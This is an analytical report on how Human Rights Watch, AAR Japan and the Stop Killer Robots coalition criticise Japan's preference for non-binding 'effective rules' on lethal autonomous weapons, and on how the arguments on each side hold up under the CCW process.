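# Civil society criticism of Japan's position on lethal autonomous weapons

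## What is Japan's position on lethal autonomous weapons?

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which campaigners call "killer robots", are weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets with lethal force without further action by an operator. An example is a drone that a soldier sends over a valley, where it searches for vehicles matching a stored profile and dives on one without anyone's approval. The term doesn't cover a drone that a pilot steers onto its target by video link.

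Japan's government says that it will not develop lethal weapons that operate completely without human involvement, and that no country should. It also says international talks on lethal autonomous weapons need to produce "effective rules" rather than legally binding ones. Human Rights Watch, the Stop Killer Robots coalition and its Japanese member, the humanitarian organisation AAR Japan, object to this stance on rules and want Japan to back a binding treaty.

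Japan and its critics largely agree on what lethal autonomous weapons are, but disagree about which of them to forbid and in what kind of document. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants binding prohibitions and restrictions, yet describes the weapons in nearly the same words as Japan. The states negotiating in Geneva also use similar words in the provisional description they recorded in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025).

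### How states make rules on weapons in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty of general provisions. Its five protocols contain the bans and limits on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each binds only the states that join it. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, counted 126 parties to the convention in July 2023 but only 97 to the protocol on explosive remnants of war. Japan has ratified the first four protocols, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic Bluebook 2025* (2025), but not the fifth.

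Any party may propose a new protocol, and in 1995 the parties banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them. But they decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 current member states can block an agreement (ABC News, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

The CCW High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2017) confirms that the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS at a Review Conference in December 2016. Every party to the convention is a member, and other states, civil society and academics may also attend, according to UNODA's *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts*. The group's latest mandate, which ran through 2026, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or a declaration. Article 36, a British advocacy group, pointed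 out in *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons* that states therefore had no mandate to negotiate a legal instrument. Treaty negotiations would need a further decision by consensus, and that question was before the Review Conference of November 2026.

A protocol on LAWS would legally bind the states that joined it. A guideline, code of conduct or political declaration is a public promise, and a state that breaks it loses some credibility. The word "prohibition" can describe either kind of commitment. The ICRC (2023), for example, described the contents of the report that the GGE adopted in May 2023 as "non-binding prohibitions and limitations". So when Japan writes that states must not permit a certain weapon, it is unclear what legal force Japan wants that statement to have.

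### The pledge and the 2024 working paper

In April 2016, Japan's delegation told a CCW meeting that the government had "no plan to develop robots with humans out of the loop". Japan quoted that sentence in a paper for the GGE, *Possible outcome of 2019 Group of Governmental Experts and future actions* (2019), and restated it as having no plan to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. Ambassador Nobushige Takamizawa repeated the pledge in Geneva the same week, according to the news report *In 'Killer Robots' debate, Japan shuns fully automated arms* (2019). These are statements of intention, which a later government could revise without breaking any treaty. They also don't rule out all autonomous weapons. Japan said in the 2019 paper that it intended to develop and operate ones that remain under meaningful human control, partly to save manpower.

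Japan gave its fullest statement on 24 May 2024, after the UN General Assembly had asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working paper submitted by Japan to the United Nations on emerging technologies* (2024) starts from the description of LAWS given above, then argues against basing rules on a definition. The ministry reasons that autonomy is a matter of degree and technology keeps changing, so a line based only on the degree of autonomy would be hard to maintain. It argues that rules should cover weapon systems and what they do, not the underlying technology, because civilian industry uses it too.

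The ministry bases its case for human involvement on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, though it concedes that IHL does not explicitly require such involvement. IHL binds the parties to a conflict, and a machine cannot be held responsible for a breach. A weapon that operates without people may behave in ways its users did not intend and harm civilians, and it may then be unclear which commander was responsible. The ministry concludes that such weapons have "not necessarily reached a stage of ensuring compliance with IHL", and renews its pledge for that reason. It adds the qualification "at least in the present moment", which suggests that it objects to the current state of the technology and does not consider it wrong in principle for a machine to decide to kill.

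The paper then divides autonomous weapons into those that states must prohibit everywhere and those that they should restrict. The prohibited group has two classes: weapons that cannot be used in accordance with IHL, and lethal autonomous weapons that operate completely without human involvement.

For all other systems, the ministry proposes that states limit the types of target a system can engage, and how long, over what area and on what scale it operates, for instance with self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanisms. The drone over the valley might be restricted to attacking armoured vehicles, kept within a set boundary and timed to end its flight. The paper gives no figures for any of these limits, so one state could allow twenty minutes over open sea and another a week over a province, and both would be following the paper provided each judged that its use complied with IHL.

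The scheme requires commanders and operators to exercise an "appropriate" level of human judgment, for which they need enough information about the weapon to make it act as they intend. They must also operate it within a responsible chain of command, so that someone is accountable for the result. The ministry does not say what level of judgment is appropriate or require a person to approve each target. Five years earlier, Japan had called "meaningful human control" indispensable for lethal weapons, and the critics use that phrase as their standard. In 2024 the ministry observed that states disagree about such terms, and that what counts as "meaningful" may vary with the weapon, its operational status and future technology.

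The last safeguard is legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state developing or acquiring a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The ministry supports such reviews for autonomous weapons and suggests that states share good practice, but it leaves each state to choose its own method and judge the legality of its own weapons.

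### How much would the second prohibition cover?

The first prohibited class adds little to existing law. IHL already forbids the use of any weapon that causes unnecessary suffering by its nature or is inherently indiscriminate, autonomous or not, and the ministry mainly extends the bar from use to development. Whatever is new in Japan's proposed prohibitions has to come from the second class. In the English text, a weapon belongs to that class if it

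- is an autonomous weapon system with lethal force,
- operates "completely without human involvement",
- does "not involve an appropriate level of human judgment", and
- "cannot be operated within a responsible chain of human command and control".

If a weapon must meet all of these conditions to be prohibited, the prohibition covers very few weapons. The drone over the valley is not covered because it fails the second condition: an officer ordered the launch and a soldier carried out the order, so there was some human involvement. This holds even if the officer had no idea how the software tells an armoured vehicle from a school bus, because poor judgment alone is not enough to prohibit the weapon. The final condition excludes nearly all remaining weapons, since it is met only if nobody *could* operate the weapon within a chain of command, and an army can operate almost any weapon that way.

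The ministry also writes that states should consider human involvement throughout a weapon's life cycle, which narrows the prohibited class further. If design, testing and the order to deploy all count as involvement, it is hard to name a weapon with none. The prohibition would then cover something like a machine that decides for itself when to start fighting, which few armed forces would want. Most of the weapons people argue about fit Japan's description of LAWS ("without *further* intervention") but not its criterion for prohibition ("*completely* without human involvement"). Japan would restrict these weapons but still allow them.

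The last two conditions can also be read more generously, as explaining what "without human involvement" means. The ministry's own Japanese summary, *ＬＡＷＳ分野における新興技術に係る我が国国連提出作業文書 要約*, supports this reading. Its phrases about judgment and command end in *yō na*, roughly "of the kind that", which can introduce a description as easily as an extra condition. Where the English has "cannot be operated", the Japanese is closer to "operation cannot be ensured", a condition that more weapons would meet. Japan's disarmament mission in Geneva kept the same wording in a January 2025 briefing, *自律型致死兵器システム（ＬＡＷＳ）に関する国際的な議論の現状*. On this reading, a launch by an officer who does not understand the weapon might not count as human involvement, and the class would include some weapons. How many would depend on the meaning of "appropriate", which is undefined.

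The Defence Ministry has since had to turn the formula into a working test. On 6 June 2025, Defence Minister Nakatani announced guidelines on AI in weapons research, *装備品等の研究開発における責任あるＡＩ適用ガイドライン* (Japan's Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani*, 2025). Under the guidelines, reviewers examine any planned prototype in which machine-learning output affects a destructive function. They ask whether the concept secures appropriate human judgment and a responsible chain of command and, separately, whether the project is a fully autonomous lethal weapon beyond human involvement. A project that fails the review stops. If a wrong answer to either question is enough to fail, the domestic test is much stricter than the narrow reading of the text Japan sent to the UN.

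The guidelines have limits. The Defence Ministry presents compliance with IHL as a legal requirement, but it presents the rule against fully autonomous weapons as a reflection of Japan's policy "at present", which it may review if international discussion produces new thinking. The guidelines also bind nobody outside Japan. The Japanese wording and the domestic test make it likely that officials in Tokyo have the wider meaning in mind. But other governments read the English text, and a state that preferred the narrow meaning could find support for it there.

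### The 2023 draft articles

For the details of its proposed restrictions, the Foreign Ministry refers repeatedly to *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), which Japan had already submitted to the GGE that March with Australia, Canada, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The draft articles go through the main principles of IHL one by one and set out measures for each.

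Article 1 deals with design. Nobody may design an autonomous weapon to target civilians, to cause civilian harm that would invariably be excessive, or to conduct attacks for which its commanders and operators would not be responsible. Developers may build only systems whose effects people can anticipate and control as the circumstances require. Article 1 also includes the limits on targets, duration, area and scale as features for developers to consider. The next four articles concern use. Commanders must intend to strike military objectives, must not authorise an attack when they expect excessive civilian harm, and need to assess which precautions are feasible, such as choosing another time or place. Article 5 adds that an autonomous weapon may itself be a precaution, if using it would endanger civilians less than the alternatives. Article 6 calls for training, the reporting and investigation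 of incidents, and a responsible chain of command. No article singles out weapons that operate completely without human involvement, so on that point Japan's 2024 paper went beyond what Japan had agreed with its partners.

The articles are meant to clarify what IHL already requires. Although their numbering and frequent use of "must" make the document look like a draft treaty, under Article 7 they "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation". The United States gave the reasoning in its own submission to the UN, arguing that IHL already supplies the prohibitions and regulations and that states should spell out how they apply to LAWS. On that view, a commander who ignored the articles would do wrong only by breaking existing law. Poland joined as a sponsor in May 2023, and the version listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental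 Experts* also includes Czechia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania as sponsors.

### "Not legal bindingness, but rather effective rules"

In the 2024 paper, the Foreign Ministry repeats an earlier view that the Geneva talks need to deliver "not legal bindingness, but rather effective rules". It names codes of conduct, guidelines, good practices and political declarations as ways forward, and links effectiveness to consensus among all the states concerned, including those with advanced technology. Japan was still calling for "effective rules" under the CCW eighteen months later, in its *Working paper* (2025) for the convention's annual meeting.

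This sentence is compatible with rejecting the weapons, and press coverage of the paper could easily have given readers the impression that Japan supported a ban treaty. In July 2024, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Japan takes stand against fully autonomous lethal weapons, submits policy to UN* that Japan believed such arms should never be allowed worldwide, but did not mention its view on whether rules should be legally binding.

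Japan declined to support a treaty, but in softer terms than some of its partners used. Australia "does not currently support the negotiation of a legally binding instrument", according to the overview of national submissions by Stop Killer Robots (2024). The Japanese paper has no such statement about negotiations. It sets out what Japan thinks the outcome requires and leaves open what Japan would do if other states moved to start treaty talks.

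To block a treaty under the consensus rule, a state has to object when the others are ready to agree. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia did so in November 2026, when it blocked formal negotiations. In the ABC News report on the same meeting, activists accused "military powers like Russia and the United States" of blocking stronger language. The report does not mention Japan.

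## Who criticises Japan's position, and what do they want it to do?

Most of the published criticism comes from one network, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch, AAR Japan and other non-governmental organisations launched in April 2013. By October 2025 it had more than 270 member organisations in over 70 countries, according to Stop Killer Robots' *80th session of the United Nations General Assembly, First Committee* (2025). When Mary Wareham lobbied Japanese ministers in 2019, she was both the campaign's global coordinator and the arms advocacy director of Human Rights Watch, and AAR Japan sat on the campaign's leadership body. When these groups ask the same thing of Japan, they are repeating a shared position rather than assessing Japanese policy independently.

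### AAR Japan's appeals

AAR Japan came to the issue through its work with landmine survivors. In May 2014 it sent its president, Yukie Osa, and a staff member, Natsuki Matsumoto, to Geneva for an informal CCW meeting, the first multinational talks on restricting these weapons. Osa spoke there about the need for restrictions, and AAR Japan's *Attending the experts’ meeting in Switzerland* (2014) compares the challenge to that posed by atomic bombs.

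AAR Japan returned to that comparison in August 2015, on the 70th anniversary of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Prevent another Hiroshima or Nagasaki*, the organisation renewed its call for a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. It doubted that a machine could tell a combatant who is trying to surrender from one preparing to fight, and asked who would be legally responsible if the machine killed civilians. It also feared that leaders would start wars more readily if their own soldiers faced less risk. Landmines and cluster munitions were already in wide use when AAR Japan began campaigning against them, but governments could still act in time on autonomous weapons. AAR Japan believed that a country with Japan's past has a duty to halt the development of another inhumane weapon.

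This is more a moral appeal than a criticism of a particular policy. The government could accept nearly all of it and reply that it had no plan to build such weapons, as one of its officials said the following year. But AAR Japan wanted a ban that would apply to everyone, and a promise about Japan's own arsenal would not stop development elsewhere.

AAR Japan was gentle with the government in its reports from Geneva. Its *Accelerate International Deliberations to Ban Killer Robots* (2015) mentions Japan only as one of the governments that spoke at that year's CCW meeting. The organisation spoke at the Review Conference of December 2016, where seven NGOs demanded faster talks and an immediate ban on use. Afterwards AAR Japan again noted that Japan had made a statement, but did not object to anything in it.

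### Lobbying in Tokyo

Human Rights Watch and AAR Japan took the campaign to Japanese officials and politicians in March 2016. *Report on Japan visit by Campaign to Stop Killer Robots coordinator* (Wareham, 2016) describes a public talk in Tokyo that drew some 80 people, including representatives of Human Rights Now, Peace Boat, the Japan Federation of Bar Associations, the Japan Campaign to Ban Landmines and Pugwash Japan. Their attendance shows interest in the subject but doesn't commit their groups to the campaign's demands.

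The day before the talk, Wareham and AAR Japan met Taku Otsuka, a member of parliament for the governing Liberal Democratic Party responsible for defence issues. Otsuka told them that robots suited Japan's defence choices but that fully autonomous weapons did not fit its "purely defensive policy". He was worried about military research in China, and suggested that the campaign look at the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. Otsuka therefore agreed with his visitors that Japan should not build fully autonomous weapons, but Wareham recorded no promise from him to support a treaty. His worry about China could be a reason to support one, since a treaty might restrain China if it joined, but it could just as easily make Japan reluctant to accept limits that China might refuse.

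Wareham returned in September 2019 for a symposium at the University of Tokyo, and this time met Foreign Minister Taro Kono and Defence Minister Takeshi Iwaya. Japan had by then told the GGE that meaningful human control was indispensable for lethal weapons. In a Human Rights Watch statement, Wareham called on Japan to act on that position by working with like-minded countries to open negotiations on a treaty banning killer robots. She also said Japan should give up its "back-seat role" and take the lead, as a country that had already supported the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions.

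Critics wanted Japan to do much more than avoid obstructing a treaty. Human Rights Watch blamed the weak result of that August's CCW meeting on Russia and the United States, which had repeatedly rejected any mention of "human control" in the final report. It criticised Japan for agreeing with the principle but leaving others to make it law.

A few days after Wareham met the ministers, DW's *Japan under pressure to join campaign against killer robots* (2019) reported that the government had issued no statement on the issue since then. Jeff Kingston, who directed Asian Studies at Temple University's Tokyo campus, told DW that Japan might hesitate because it has dangerous neighbours and would not want to rule out useful weapons, and because robots could make up for the shortage of recruits in an ageing country.

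### The 2020 survey and the 2023 testimony

Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots*, a 2020 survey of the positions of 97 countries, has a short entry on Japan. It credits Japan with supporting the start of multilateral talks in 2013 and attending every CCW meeting on the subject from 2014 to 2019. It also quotes the government's pledge, records that Japan had not supported calls for a ban treaty, and mentions a regional meeting that the Foreign Ministry planned to hold in December 2020.

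Japan's combination of views was common. Canada said it had no plans ever to acquire such weapons, but its officials did not support treaty negotiations. Its prime minister, however, had told his foreign minister to advance efforts towards a ban. Many other governments in the survey had voiced concern about losing human control without backing a treaty.

Human Rights Watch recommended that all states negotiate a treaty and adopt national laws and policies that prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. The Japanese Defence Ministry's 2025 guidelines only partly meet the second recommendation, because they apply only to research and development.

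The group criticised Japan's preference for voluntary rules most directly on 22 February 2023, when its Japan director, Kanae Doi, testified to an Upper House commission of inquiry on diplomacy and security. In *Japan Parliament Inquiry on "Building a New International Order"*, Doi (2023) pointed out that Japan said it had no intention of developing weapons without meaningful human control, yet did not support negotiations on a binding instrument. She said voluntary commitments such as a code of conduct or political declaration "are not the answer". She urged Japan to support negotiations through "an alternative process", because the talks had reached a stalemate under the CCW's consensus rule.

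In the same testimony, Doi welcomed Japan's endorsement of a non-binding political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas and asked the government to apply it in the way that best protects civilians. But she thought autonomous weapons needed more than a non-binding declaration because they were likely to change the nature of warfare and might lower the threshold for using force. These reasons explain why she considered the matter serious, but they do not show why a declaration would fail to deal with it. In its 2020 survey, Human Rights Watch had argued more carefully that declarations and codes of conduct have value but are insufficient by themselves.

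The Foreign Ministry's working paper, fifteen months later, showed no movement towards her view.

### Recent appeals rarely mention Japan

Doi's testimony appears to be the latest substantial criticism from this network that singles out Japan. Since the ministry submitted its paper in May 2024, AAR Japan, Human Rights Now, Peace Boat, the bar federation and the Network Against Japan Arms Trade appear to have published no criticism of the government's stance on LAWS.

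Since then, they and their allies have mostly addressed their publications to all states. Soka Gakkai International (SGI), a Buddhist organisation with roots in Japan, has belonged to the coalition since 2018. SGI's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) called for treaty negotiations and a ban on systems designed to attack human targets. It addressed an argument made by "states that remain reluctant to regulate", but did not say whether Japan was one of them. In November 2026, Amnesty International joined a similar appeal to UN member states, which Common Dreams covered in *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* (2026).

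Some of these appeals still conflict with Japan's position. In February 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) told leaders at a summit on military AI in Spain that "unenforceable guidelines" were not enough, and guidelines are one of the options Japan favours. But a government can disagree with a general appeal without being its target. When the coalition's director, Nicole van Rooijen, described the opponents of a treaty that November, she named the United States, Israel and Russia, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). Campaigners may have concentrated on the governments they thought most likely to block a treaty.

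The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 is milder in its criticism. After the Review Conference failed to open treaty negotiations, the site judged Japan's preference for "effective rules" reasonable in a commentary in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). But it wanted the government to tell the public by March 2027 whether it would keep that position, which countries it wanted to take part and what rules it hoped to make.

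### What the treaty would contain

The campaign's early statements asked for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It now asks for a treaty that would forbid some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The main elements are

- a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force,
- a ban on systems that people cannot control in that way,
- a ban on systems that target people, and
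- rules to keep all other autonomous weapons under human control.

The change is smaller than it may seem, because Human Rights Watch's 2019 statement already described a duty of meaningful human control as "effectively equivalent to a ban" on weapons that lack it. Stop Killer Robots (2025) told a UN meeting that it had sought a binding instrument to ensure such control since 2013.

Human Rights Watch gave its most detailed recent account of human control on 1 September 2026, when it urged the GGE to adopt its own draft text. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists components of that control, including a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether an attack meets legal obligations and ethical considerations. States would limit the type of target, the duration, area and scale of an operation, and the number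 of engagements. Only a human could change the target or the mission parameters, and people would need to be able to deactivate the weapon. Human Rights Watch also wanted to keep provisions requiring systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

The people using a weapon must understand it too. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) calls users' "functional understanding" a key component of meaningful human control, and argues that nobody can be meaningfully accountable without it. The officer who orders the launch of the drone over the valley would need to know how it recognises an armoured vehicle and when it might mistake a school bus for one. An officer who didn't know this would lack meaningful human control, even with a proper chain of command and a timer on the flight. If the software were so unpredictable that no officer could know, the treaty would ban the drone itself.

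Much of this resembles the restrictions in Japan's 2024 paper. The critics would require a commander to understand more, but their standard doesn't settle every case either. They set no maximum flight time or area for the drone, so negotiators would still have to decide how much control is "meaningful".

The ban on targeting people would go further than anything Japan has proposed. The treaty would forbid a soldier to load the drone with a profile of a human being instead of a vehicle, however well the soldier understood the software. Japan's paper would restrict the types of target but does not separately prohibit human targets. The draft text that Human Rights Watch wanted states to adopt did not prohibit them either, and the group was content to leave this addition to the negotiations.

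It also wanted the treaty to refer to international human rights law. The group and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic argue in Human Rights Watch's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that autonomous weapons threaten rights in peacetime as well as war, including the rights to life, privacy and peaceful assembly. For example, a police force might use one against a crowd. The Foreign Ministry's case for human involvement is based on international humanitarian law, which would not ordinarily cover that use.

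In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots also asked the November conference for a mandate to negotiate a protocol within one year. It said that if a state blocked consensus, others could seek negotiations through a written proposal under Article 8 of the CCW. The UN Secretary-General would then ask every party for its view, and if a majority of at least 65 parties agreed, that would be enough to convene a negotiating conference open to all states.

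Stop Killer Robots wrote that the states that "still value international law" must negotiate without the others if necessary. For Japan, following this advice would mean supporting negotiations even if Russia or the United States refused to take part. That conflicts with the Foreign Ministry's view that effective rules depend on consensus.

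## Do the arguments against a binding treaty hold up?

### Must the advanced military powers take part?

The Foreign Ministry argues for consensus on the grounds that rules won't work without the technologically advanced states. If the likely makers of these weapons refused to join a treaty, it would restrain only countries that were willing to hold back on their own.

Critics, including Wareham in 2019, reply that Japan joined the treaties banning anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, although the United States, Russia and China joined neither. In its 2024 submission to the UN, Human Rights Watch also argued that a binding treaty influences states outside it, and even armed groups, because it stigmatises the weapon. The group's answer to the ministry depends on this influence, but it named no outside state whose behaviour had changed.

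Kaneko (2024) draws a different lesson from the same two treaties in *Possible conclusion regarding the regulation of LAWS under the CCW*, an article in the journal of the Japanese navy's staff college. On landmines, the CCW parties first tightened an existing protocol by consensus. Campaigners thought it too weak, and willing states then agreed a full ban outside the CCW. Countries that rejected the ban could still join the moderate protocol. On cluster munitions, the willing states finished their ban before the CCW had agreed anything. They then had no reason to accept a weaker protocol, so the CCW talks collapsed and there is still no widely shared rule. Kaneko expects a LAWS treaty without the key states to have no effect, and thinks pressuring them from outside isn't worth losing the chance of a modest rule they would accept.

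This is a good argument for not leaving the CCW too early, but it gives little support to non-binding rules. The landmine protocol that Kaneko credits with wide reach is legally binding, and so is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. The ministry conflates whether the major powers must agree with whether their agreement should be law. Japan could insist on consensus and still ask for a protocol, though neither side seems to have made this point. Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, found a similar problem in the wider debate after interviewing representatives from every UN regional group. States weigh many considerations in private, but in public they falsely appear to be choosing only whether to negotiate a treaty.

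The outcome Japan prefers also requires consensus, so it faces the same veto as a treaty. By Kaneko's own account, Russia had rejected even a political declaration as premature, and the most he hoped for was an agreed collection of best practices. In *軍事 AI に関する国際的な議論の動向及び取組みのご紹介*, the lawyer Arimoto (有本, 2025) attributes the lack of progress on binding norms to the caution of some states under the consensus rule. Human Rights Watch had concluded by 2024 that negotiating a new instrument in the CCW was impossible. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the November conference failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate one.

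According to Edwards, Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against. Which countries are holding out matters more to Japan than how many. In October 2026, Russia, North Korea and the United States voted against a UN resolution calling for negotiations, and China abstained. 日本時事新聞 argued that a protocol without these states would bind Japan while leaving its neighbours' weapons unregulated.

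A treaty would leave neighbours that don't join it unregulated, but so would a voluntary code. Japan has also already renounced weapons that operate completely without human involvement, so a treaty banning only those would not require it to give up anything more. (This is our inference, and neither side has made it.) The neighbours' absence is a better objection to the treaty critics want, which would also restrict weapons Japan means to keep.

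### Does existing law already cover these weapons?

The Foreign Ministry relies on international humanitarian law to keep people responsible for what their weapons do. In the ministry's view, if a commander breaks the law with a weapon that can be used lawfully, that does not make the weapon itself illegal.

"International law was written for humans, not machines," Wareham replied in the 2019 Human Rights Watch statement. In its UN submission, Human Rights Watch argued that soldiers have to distinguish civilians from fighters who look like them, often from subtle cues that a machine could not interpret. Soldiers also have to judge, as the situation changes, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. When a machine gets this wrong, there may be nobody to convict. The group considers it legally difficult, and arguably unfair, to hold operators criminally responsible for something they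 could neither predict nor control, and it sees further obstacles to suing the manufacturer.

Governments satisfied with existing law answer that the state and its commanders stay responsible whatever weapon they use. According to Kaneko, the United States adds that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or malfunction is not in itself a violation of IHL. He agrees, because he doubts that states would treat an accident with an existing weapon as a violation either, and he thinks a state would owe compensation at most. A commander who launches a weapon without knowing what it will do may be at fault for launching it, though the ministry hasn't made this argument.

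These replies deal with compensation better than with crime. Kaneko is sceptical of a treaty, but he says the states relying on IHL haven't answered their critics directly. If the law has gaps, national procedures built on it will have the same gaps. Israel says these systems will behave as people programmed them, but it doesn't explain why the critics' fears are mistaken.

Japan's position is more awkward than its partners' because it agrees with some of the critics' case. The ministry already wants to prohibit weapons that operate completely without human involvement, partly because they make it unclear who is responsible, so it can hardly argue that existing law makes a treaty on those weapons unnecessary. The critics don't appear to have pressed this point.

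Japanese officials have not settled who is responsible even for AI that assists commanders. On 1 December 2026, the Communist lawmaker Taku Yamazoe asked in an Upper House committee who would answer for mistaken orders or actions under the Defence Ministry's new AI policy. A ministry official said only that the ministry would keep studying the question, according to the party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata. The Foreign Ministry wants to keep such military AI separate from the discussion of LAWS, so the exchange doesn't prove a responsibility gap for autonomous weapons, but it makes the general assurance that responsibility will be clear less convincing.

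### Undefined weapons and civilian robots

Shoichi Nagayoshi, then senior deputy director of the Foreign Ministry's conventional arms division, spoke in a personal capacity after Wareham at AAR Japan's public talk in March 2016. Wareham recorded him as saying that LAWS did not exist yet and that people discussing them talked past each other, some meaning armed drones under human supervision and others fully autonomous weapons. He wanted more time for work on a definition. He also said that Japan, as a country advanced in robotics and AI, should keep those technologies for non-military purposes, and that states must not prohibit their peaceful use.

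His complaint about definitions was fair in 2016 but is a weak reason to oppose a treaty now. The ministry wrote in 2024 that discussion could advance "even if a definition of LAWS itself does not exist". The GGE has since agreed on a description of these weapons, which the November 2026 conference endorsed along with the rest of the group's elements.

The critics also have a good answer to the concern that a treaty would hamper civilian technology. Human Rights Watch would apply the treaty only to weapons that select and engage targets by processing sensor data, so it would not cover rescue robots or self-driving cars. The ministry takes the same approach. In 2019 the CCW parties also accepted a guiding principle that their measures should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology, and a treaty could repeat it.

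The remaining problem is enforcement. In *今後の軍事科学技術の進展と軍備管理等に係る一考察*, a paper for the Defence Ministry's research institute, Kawaguchi (川口礼人) points out that industry wants the technologies used in LAWS anyway, so somebody could always divert them to weapons. He thinks effective regulation needs a shared definition and several layers of rules covering states, companies and research bodies. Human Rights Watch wants to ban the development of some weapons as well as their use, and suggests verification. An inspector might then have to examine whether a company's image-recognition software was meant for a delivery robot or a weapon. Neither side has explained how far such checks would reach into civilian work.

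Kaneko warns that a loose definition could also cover weapons that armed forces already use. He would not class a weapon as fully autonomous if people can monitor it and call off its attack. By that definition, ship defences such as Phalanx, which shoots down incoming missiles under human supervision, would not be fully autonomous. The critics' treaty would probably regulate such systems rather than ban them, because they don't target people.

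### Security and military need

The ministry's remaining reason is "a challenging security environment", in which it says rules must balance humanitarian concerns against military ones. It argues that weapons with some autonomous functions, kept under human command, can reduce human error and save manpower.

*International Regulation of "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems" (LAWS)* (Akimoto, 2019) cites two Japanese experts who make the military case more bluntly. Satoshi Morimoto, a former defence minister, argued that Japan should develop AI-equipped defences because its population is shrinking, and that its forces could then operate with less fear of death. Heigo Sato of Takushoku University, who attended the Geneva talks as an arms control expert, wrote that prohibiting a military technology puts a state at a disadvantage because it may need the technology later.

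Human Rights Watch also makes security arguments. It expects an arms race, and fears that the weapons will reach states and armed groups with no regard for the law. It adds that machines could react so quickly that a conflict would spiral out of control. These are reasons for all countries to hold back together, but they don't settle what Japan should do if China won't. In 2019, Human Rights Watch listed China among the countries calling for a ban, but only on use. Such a ban would leave China free to develop and stockpile the weapons, so it would do little to reassure Japanese planners.

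The ministry hasn't named a weapon that Japan needs and that a treaty would ban. The critics would let Japan keep most of the systems that the ministry praises, provided people control them. The clearest exception is a weapon that selects people as targets.

### One drone, two kinds of target

Suppose an enemy fleet is approaching a Japanese island. A commander sends a drone over a fixed area of sea for two hours, and the drone chooses which landing craft to attack and when. Later the commander sets the same drone to choose targets among people on the beach. Neither the ministry nor its critics have discussed this case, so the results below are inferences from their published tests.

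Both sides would count the drone as an autonomous weapon. 日本時事新聞 reports that the GGE's description excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out choose the specific target and the timing. This commander has chosen only the type of target, the area and the two-hour window.

The tests give much the same result at sea. A person ordered the launch, so Japan's prohibition on weapons operating completely without human involvement does not apply, at least if read narrowly. The ministry would want limits on target, time and area, which the commander has set, and enough information to make the drone act as intended. Human Rights Watch would also allow the attack if the commander understood how the drone recognised a landing craft and could rely on it not to sink a ferry, and if the drone could be deactivated in flight. The main difference is that an officer who ignored these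 conditions would breach a treaty under the critics' scheme but only a guideline under Japan's, unless the attack also violated IHL.

| | Landing craft at sea | People on the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's test | Allowed, with restrictions | Depends on whether the drone can comply with IHL |
| Critics' test | Allowed, with meaningful human control | Banned |

Under Japan's test, the commander in the beach example may not use a drone that attacks anything shaped like a human being, because it will also hit medics, the wounded and soldiers trying to surrender. If the software could reliably recognise those people and no civilians were nearby, Japan's paper would permit the attack. The critics' treaty would forbid it however good the software was. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine choosing whom to kill reduces people to data points and strips them of their dignity. Negotiators would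 still have to decide whether to ban the drone itself or only the setting that makes it attack people.

Kaneko doubts that the line between targeting people and targeting equipment makes sense. A weapon that destroys a tank or an aircraft also kills the crew, so the result is nearly the same as targeting them directly. He says that campaigners need to explain why a human may kill an enemy soldier and a machine may not. This seriously challenges the argument from dignity, because soldiers in a landing craft also die by a machine's choice.

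The critics can better defend their position by pointing to a practical difference between the two targets. A landing craft usually remains a lawful target throughout the battle, whereas a soldier who drops a rifle or is badly wounded stops being one within seconds. AAR Japan raised this problem in 2015, when it asked whether a machine could recognise surrender. The problem supports a ban while machines are bad at such judgments, but not necessarily after they improve.

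### Motives behind the stated reasons

Akimoto thinks the official reasons only partly explain Japan's position. He applies four theories of international relations to Japan's policy and finds that national interest and the American alliance most easily explain its reluctance. Japan wants to protect technology that has both civilian and military uses. It also wants "semi-autonomous" defences, which it could develop without breaking its pledge on fully autonomous weapons. In December 2018, the cabinet adopted defence guidelines that included investment in AI-related equipment.

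Akimoto's evidence for these two interests is fairly direct. As early as 2015, Japanese delegates told the CCW that it was hard to separate civil from military robotics. Kaneko writes openly that Japan has not ruled out developing LAWS short of full autonomy, and that more self-restraint than necessary would harm the national interest.

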